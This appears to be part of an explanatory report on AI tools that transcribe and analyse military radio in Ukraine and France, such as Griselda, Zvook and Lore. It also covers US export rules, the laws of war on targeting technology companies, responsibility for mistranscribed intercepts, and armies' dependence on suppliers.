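Ukraine has software that processes intercepted Russian speech. The best-documented example is Griselda, which Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, announced in 2023. Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence* reports that its developers were working with the defence ministry, the security service and parts of the armed forces, including special operations troops. The team included volunteers, veterans, serving soldiers, sociologists and programmers. Griselda therefore has named users, unlike Primer's radio software.

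The announcement described a system that combined information from satellites, drones, social networks, news media and hacked enemy databases. The examples did not include radio, so it is unclear whether Griselda was already processing intercepts in 2023. It was processing them by the time of a 2025 CSIS report, for which the company's founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, gave an interview.

Teplukhin described two main uses. One is to find important information in military group chats, some of which receive thousands of messages a day. The other is to process intercepted Russian audio from multiple sources. Armies have traditionally needed something like a large call centre of analysts to transcribe the recordings, work out what they mean and pull out the details.

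Griselda transcribes intercepts automatically and analyses their meaning. It also identifies people, places and other key details, much as Primer's software did, and links related ones in a graph. For instance, if one intercept links a call sign to a battalion and another links the same call sign to a village, an analyst can infer from the graph that the battalion may be near the village. An analyst who read the two transcripts weeks apart might miss this connection. However, if the speech recogniser confuses two similar call signs, the graph may place the battalion near the wrong village.

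The results go to Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map, which is separate from Primer's product of the same name. Drone operators who see a report on the map can fly to the location and check it, which is an advantage over a transcript that nobody compares with events. These checks work best for things that stay in place, such as a vehicle park, and are of little use when the intercept is an order to fire in five minutes.

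Teplukhin, whose company makes the system, told CSIS that the automation cuts the need for human labour by an estimated 99%. It is not clear which jobs he was counting. A saving on that scale would leave very few people to check the results. As a hypothetical example, if the system handled 10,000 intercepts a day and the one remaining analyst could listen to 200, the software would determine which 9,800 went unheard.

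The speed claim is also hard to interpret. According to Militarnyi's report of the announcement, Fedorov said that someone receives information 28 seconds after it appears in the system. That excludes any delay before the information enters the system. He also mentioned four levels of verification, which used automatic analysis and neural networks, but didn't say how many involved a person.

CSIS wrote that Griselda had markedly improved speed and accuracy, but it gave no accuracy figures. It did give them for Zvook, another Ukrainian system, which listens for aircraft, drones and missiles using microphones and curved mirrors that concentrate the sound. Each station costs about $500, and together they cover roughly 20,000 square kilometres. They can hear drones up to 4.8 kilometres away and cruise missiles up to 6.9 kilometres away, and a detection usually reaches Delta within 12 seconds.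 Zvook's false positive rate is 1.6%. That figure doesn't include the drones it misses, but Primer and Griselda have each published less about their accuracy.

Drone sounds are also easier to learn than soldiers' codes. The Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to teach the software the sound of a new type of drone, while the Bunnies of Cherkess needed months to learn one set of Russian codes. Soldiers can also change their code words for shells if they suspect someone is listening, whereas a drone's engine makes much the same noise either way.

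Still, the CSIS report supports part of Primer's argument from 2022. Gourley had written that armies would do better with several models they could adapt quickly than with one perfect algorithm. CSIS found that small models trained for particular tasks worked better in Ukraine than a single model meant to do everything. It also reported that Ukrainian military agencies were making it easier for approved outside developers to train and test models on vetted data. Access to such data would have been valuable to Primer, which had built its demonstration from whatever the public receivers picked up.

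Software like this is still far from universal in the Ukrainian forces. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press in April 2026 that AI was already helping Ukraine hold territory. But Newsday, which carried the interview, reported that full integration across the battlefield might be several years away.

### Transcribing an army's own radio

Lore, a French product, resembles Primer's demonstration in turning military radio into searchable text, but it transcribes the radio traffic of the army that owns it, not an enemy's. *From Noise to Knowledge* (Tran, 2026) describes how Florent Ogès, a former officer in a French police tactical unit, had the idea after an operation in Sudan. He had three radios open, with wind and helicopters in the background, while an aide wrote updates on a whiteboard. They had seconds to decide what to write down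 and could easily get the enemy's coordinates wrong. Ogès later co-founded Lysk, the company that makes Lore.

Lore runs on a small box that works without the internet, and staff can update it with a USB key. It transcribes radio calls, extracts information and sends it to the officers who need it. Lysk was fine-tuning Whisper for the transcription. The company had tested the product for three months during Orion, a French exercise with allied forces that ran from February to April 2026. Ogès also sees a use for the transcripts after the fighting. If an army has to justify bombing a village under the laws of war, searching its radio records without transcripts could take months.

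An army that transcribes its own radio avoids most of the problems that Primer faced. It can give the software a complete list of call signs and code words, and it knows where its units are. Its soldiers have no reason to feed the software false information, and an officer who doubts a coordinate can ask the speaker to repeat it. Even very good results from Lore would therefore be weak evidence of how well the same software would handle Russian intercepts. The founders did not give Tran an error rate from the exercise.

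In June 2026 they said they were in "active" talks with the authorities in Kyiv about a prototype for Ukrainian forces. The prototype would be similar to the existing version, which suggests it would transcribe Ukrainian soldiers rather than Russian ones.

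## What questions did it raise about commercial AI in active conflicts?

Primer's radio software, Griselda and Lore all came from private companies. When companies offer intelligence tools during a war, other groups may gain the same abilities, the companies' staff may become targets, it may be unclear who is responsible for mistakes, and an army may come to depend on its suppliers. Allen discussed the spread of these abilities, using Primer's radio work as an example. Most of the other criticism concerns larger companies, especially Palantir and SpaceX, and applies to Primer only by inference.

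### Who else gets to listen?

On WNYC, Allen compared Primer's work with the spread of commercial drones. He said the Taliban could never have invented a drone but could buy one, which gave them airborne reconnaissance that insurgents normally lack the money and engineers for. He thought AI was spreading a rough version of the National Security Agency's abilities in the same way. Knight expected such technologies to become more accessible and perhaps to change which countries have the most military power.

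In 2022 Knight thought AI was helping Ukraine much more than Russia, because the United States and its allies had given Ukraine so much of the technology. Russia had its own state intelligence services, so withholding commercial software from Ukraine would mainly have hurt the country under attack.

But Allen's example of a beneficiary was the Taliban, and Primer's method would work on anyone who used unencrypted radio, including Ukrainian soldiers, aid convoys and protesters. Encryption protects against it, but secure radios cost money and require training. As listening gets cheaper, the people most exposed will be those with the worst equipment. In spring 2022 they included part of an invading army, so it was easy to approve of the technology.

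Translation software helps most when someone has far more recordings than people who can understand them. It adds little for a militia fighting in its own district, which already knows the language and the place names. Ukraine's volunteers had more recordings than they could handle, but so does a security service that wants to monitor a region whose language few of its officers speak.

If Primer had held back, it would probably have delayed imitators only briefly, because OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that anyone could download, a few months later. Holding back would also have denied Ukraine some possible help.

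### Would US export rules cover the software?

Governments can try to limit the spread of such tools through export licences. The US Munitions List sets out the military goods, software and services that companies need the State Department's permission to export. One paragraph covers software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that analyses and produces information from the electromagnetic spectrum, including radio. This description sounds a lot like the software Primer demonstrated.

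In *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), the department explains that a revision effective in December 2014 left out the words about analysing and producing information. It then realised that exporters might think it had stopped controlling some intelligence-analysis software. It restored the words temporarily in 2015 and has kept extending them, so they applied when Primer published its post. The latest extension runs until 30 August 2028, after which the paragraph will no longer mention software or analysis unless the department acts again.

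Whether Primer's software qualified depends on the legal meaning of "specially designed". The company could have argued that it had adapted a commercial product for transcribing phone calls, and that the software processed sound files after someone else's receiver had handled the radio signal. But Primer had adapted the product to find orders and weapons in intercepted military radio, so the adapted version seems more likely to need a licence than the original. Only the government could settle the question. The current list, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), also covers services directly related to controlled software, so retraining the models for a foreign army might have needed permission too.

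A separate Commerce Department rule, BIS's *§ 742.13 Communications intercepting devices*, requires a licence for devices "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, and for related software. It applies to every destination, including Canada and the United Kingdom. It fits Primer less well, because the receivers that picked up the Russian transmissions were not Primer's and have many other uses.

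A licence requirement still allows approved sales, and the United States might well have approved one, since it was already arming Ukraine. Licensing rules would do little to stop a group abroad from combining a free speech recogniser with translation software.

### Can a software company become a target?

Allen warned in his CSIS commentary that commercial help blurs the boundaries of a conflict. He recalled that the main reason the United States gave for entering the First World War was Germany's submarine attacks on American merchant ships. He saw an "ominous echo" in Russia's cyberattacks on two satellite companies, SpaceX and Viasat, to punish them for supporting Ukraine, though he did not report an attack on Primer. Ukraine had also asked the Chinese drone maker DJI to block cloud services for Russian forces using its drones. Companies stay connected to their products long after selling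 them, so their executives make decisions with military consequences every day.

The danger has since become more explicit. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), by the legal scholar Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, describes Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. On 31 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Google, "legitimate targets".

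Such a declaration does not make an attack lawful. Under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, civilians keep their protection from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and they lose it only while they are doing so. The treaties do not define direct participation. The most widely used test comes from guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009. It is not binding, and some states and experts dispute parts of it. An act has to meet all three of these conditions:

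- **Harm.** It is likely to damage a side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected people or objects.
- **Direct causation.** It causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
- **Connection to the war.** Its design is to help one side by harming the other.

Listening to an enemy's radio can easily meet the condition of harm. The ICRC's examples include wiretapping the enemy's high command and passing on targeting information for an attack. The test concerns what an act does to the enemy, so it does not matter that Russian units spoke openly or that the receivers were public.

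Direct causation is harder to establish. The ICRC does not count workers in an ammunition factory as direct participants, even though an army cannot fight without ammunition. It does count a lookout in an ambush as one, even if several others are watching the same road. Supplying an army with services is usually indirect participation, but analysing tactical intelligence and sending it to attacking troops is direct.

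By this test, Primer's published demonstration clearly was not direct participation, because a blog post with a few examples was not part of any attack. Selling the software would probably count only as indirect participation. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) reaches that conclusion about companies that make and sell cyber tools, comparing them to arms manufacturers. But an employee who noticed map coordinates in a live intercept and sent them to a Ukrainian battery preparing to fire would probably lose protection from attack while doing so. There is no public evidence that anyone at Primer did this.

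It is harder to say whether an engineer would remain protected from attack if they kept a live feed running during an offensive without knowing which intercepts led to strikes. In Keskin Kalyon's analysis of a similar case at Palantir, most staff, such as personnel managers and engineers working on general infrastructure, would remain protected. Engineers operating its systems as part of a particular campaign might not, even if they did not know when or where each strike would happen. A stricter reading of the ICRC's guidance would require a link to a more specific operation. Some scholars would go further than Keskin Kalyon and ask how critical a person's work is to the violence, but armies could use that test to justify killing almost any expert their enemy needed. The stricter reading seems safer because an attacker can rarely see what an engineer is working on.

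Greipl and colleagues think that a company sharing intelligence about cyber threats would not be participating directly in hostilities if it did so to defend civilian property, but might be if it did so to defend a military objective. By the same reasoning, employees who warned a village that Russian guns were about to fire on it would not be participating directly, but employees who gave the same warning to a Ukrainian battery might be.

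Several rules favour company staff in doubtful cases. Horowitz, an ICRC lawyer, explains in *The Business of Battle* (2024) that technology company employees keep their protection if they are totally unaware of the harm their work causes. If an attacker is unsure whether someone is participating in hostilities, it must assume that they are not. In the ICRC's view, protection returns between separate acts of participation, although some states complain that this creates a "revolving door". An attack on Primer's staff in the United States, which was not a party to the war, would also have to satisfy the UN Charter's strict limits on the use of force.

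A company's server or building becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Greipl and colleagues point out that this advantage can be hard to show when data can take another route. Destroying one public radio receiver would achieve little if another could pick up the same frequency. A server that ran the only live feed for Ukrainian commanders would be a more plausible target, but attacking it could also harm civilian customers who use it. In *From hackers to tech companies*, Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) therefore advise companies to keep military and civilian systems apart where they can.

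### Who answers for a wrong transcript?

A Russian soldier might say "*My ne v shkole*" ("We are not in the school"). If static covers *ne* ("not"), the speech recogniser could leave it out, the translator would accurately render the rest as "We are in the school", and another program would mark the school as a place. An analyst who knows no Russian would see a clear report of enemy troops in a school, and a commander could order a strike.

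Greipl and colleagues explain that international humanitarian law does not, in principle, impose duties directly on technology companies. It binds employees whose actions are connected to a war, and it requires states to prevent violations by people under their authority. National laws can also make companies liable. The company that made the software in this example might therefore have to answer to its customer or a national court, but under the law of war, responsibility would fall mainly on the commander and the state.

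That is reasonable, because transcribing an order is very different from deciding to attack. Allen explained on WNYC that US policy treats a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One Israeli-made drone, for example, circles until an enemy radar switches on and then destroys it. Primer's software only produces text for people to read, and the company designed it so that human experts could review the output. Since an attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, a commander who bombed a school based on one unchecked transcript could not simply blame the supplier.

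This is a good answer on legal responsibility, but it only works if the people checking the transcript can find the error. "We are in the school" makes sense to a reviewer who knows no Russian. A drone might show whether soldiers were there, if there was time to send one.

Commanders also need to know how far to trust the software. A customer could test it on its own recordings, but outsiders have no error rates to judge it by. If a wrong transcript contributed to a strike, investigators might not learn that Primer's software was involved, because the company would not say whether Ukraine was using it. No such strike has been publicly linked to Primer.

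Commanders may also have less time to check AI recommendations, which would make human review less useful. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre, wants a single system to recommend decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. Humans would still decide, but Tsvok expects AI to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

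### Who decides what an army needs to know?

Armies traditionally decided what they needed and then asked companies to build it. In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) argue that technology companies increasingly define the problem and sell the solution. They write that private companies have "sought to shape Ukrainian intelligence requirements". In February 2022 Ukraine lacked software for combining large amounts of intelligence quickly, so it accepted what companies offered.

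The article describes two main dangers. First, companies that answer to investors may want different things from the state that relies on them, and some analysts fear they could shift their loyalties if there were more money elsewhere. Second, companies gain from calling their products "battle-tested", while officers may lack the skills to judge whether heavily marketed software works. The main example is Palantir, which has claimed, with little independent verification, that its software drives most targeting in Ukraine. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the article gives no example of a company changing a Ukrainian intelligence requirement.

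The paper mentions Primer once, in a passage about at least 18 American companies that were supporting Ukraine's war effort or its civilian and humanitarian needs by February 2024. It describes Primer as a provider of intelligence analysis but does not name a Ukrainian user or mention radio, so the passage does not show that Ukraine depended on Primer's radio software.

Primer's demonstration fits part of their description. The company chose the problem, decided that orders and weapons were what mattered, and then looked for customers. The Ukrainian listeners near the Serebryansky Forest also wanted to know other things, such as whether an attack was coming that night. Primer's later history also shows the risk of relying on a supplier. The company no longer advertises radio monitoring on its website, so a unit that had built its work around the feed would have needed a firm promise of continued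 support.

On the other hand, Ukraine could not wait for a fully independent system while Russian columns were approaching Kyiv, and its early reliance on foreign companies did not stop it from building its own tools. Bienvenue and colleagues present Delta, the military's shared digital map, as partly an attempt to keep control in Ukrainian hands. Delta began as a simple map and grew into software that most of the armed forces use.

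This effort continues at A1, the AI centre that the defence ministry founded in March 2026 with British support. Its launch statement, *Ministry of Defence launches first AI center of excellence*, lists combat data analysis, forecasts of enemy actions, autonomous systems and new command tools among its tasks. In a later update, *Defense AI Center “A1”*, the ministry says it is developing common standards for data quality, for protecting data and for using it to train AI. Those standards matter for independence because an army that controls its own recordings and labelled examples can retrain another company's model if a supplier leaves.

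The ministry invites foreign companies to develop and test AI with Ukraine, and the centre is not meant to replace them. The minister, Fedorov, has promoted the country as the fastest place to take an idea to the battlefield. A Ukrainian government plan also calls for a "Defence AI Factory" by December 2026 to coordinate work between the state, the armed forces and private companies, with a centre for exchanging data securely. A company with a tool like Primer's would then have a Ukrainian institution to approach, and Ukraine could more easily test the tool on its own recordings before relying on it.
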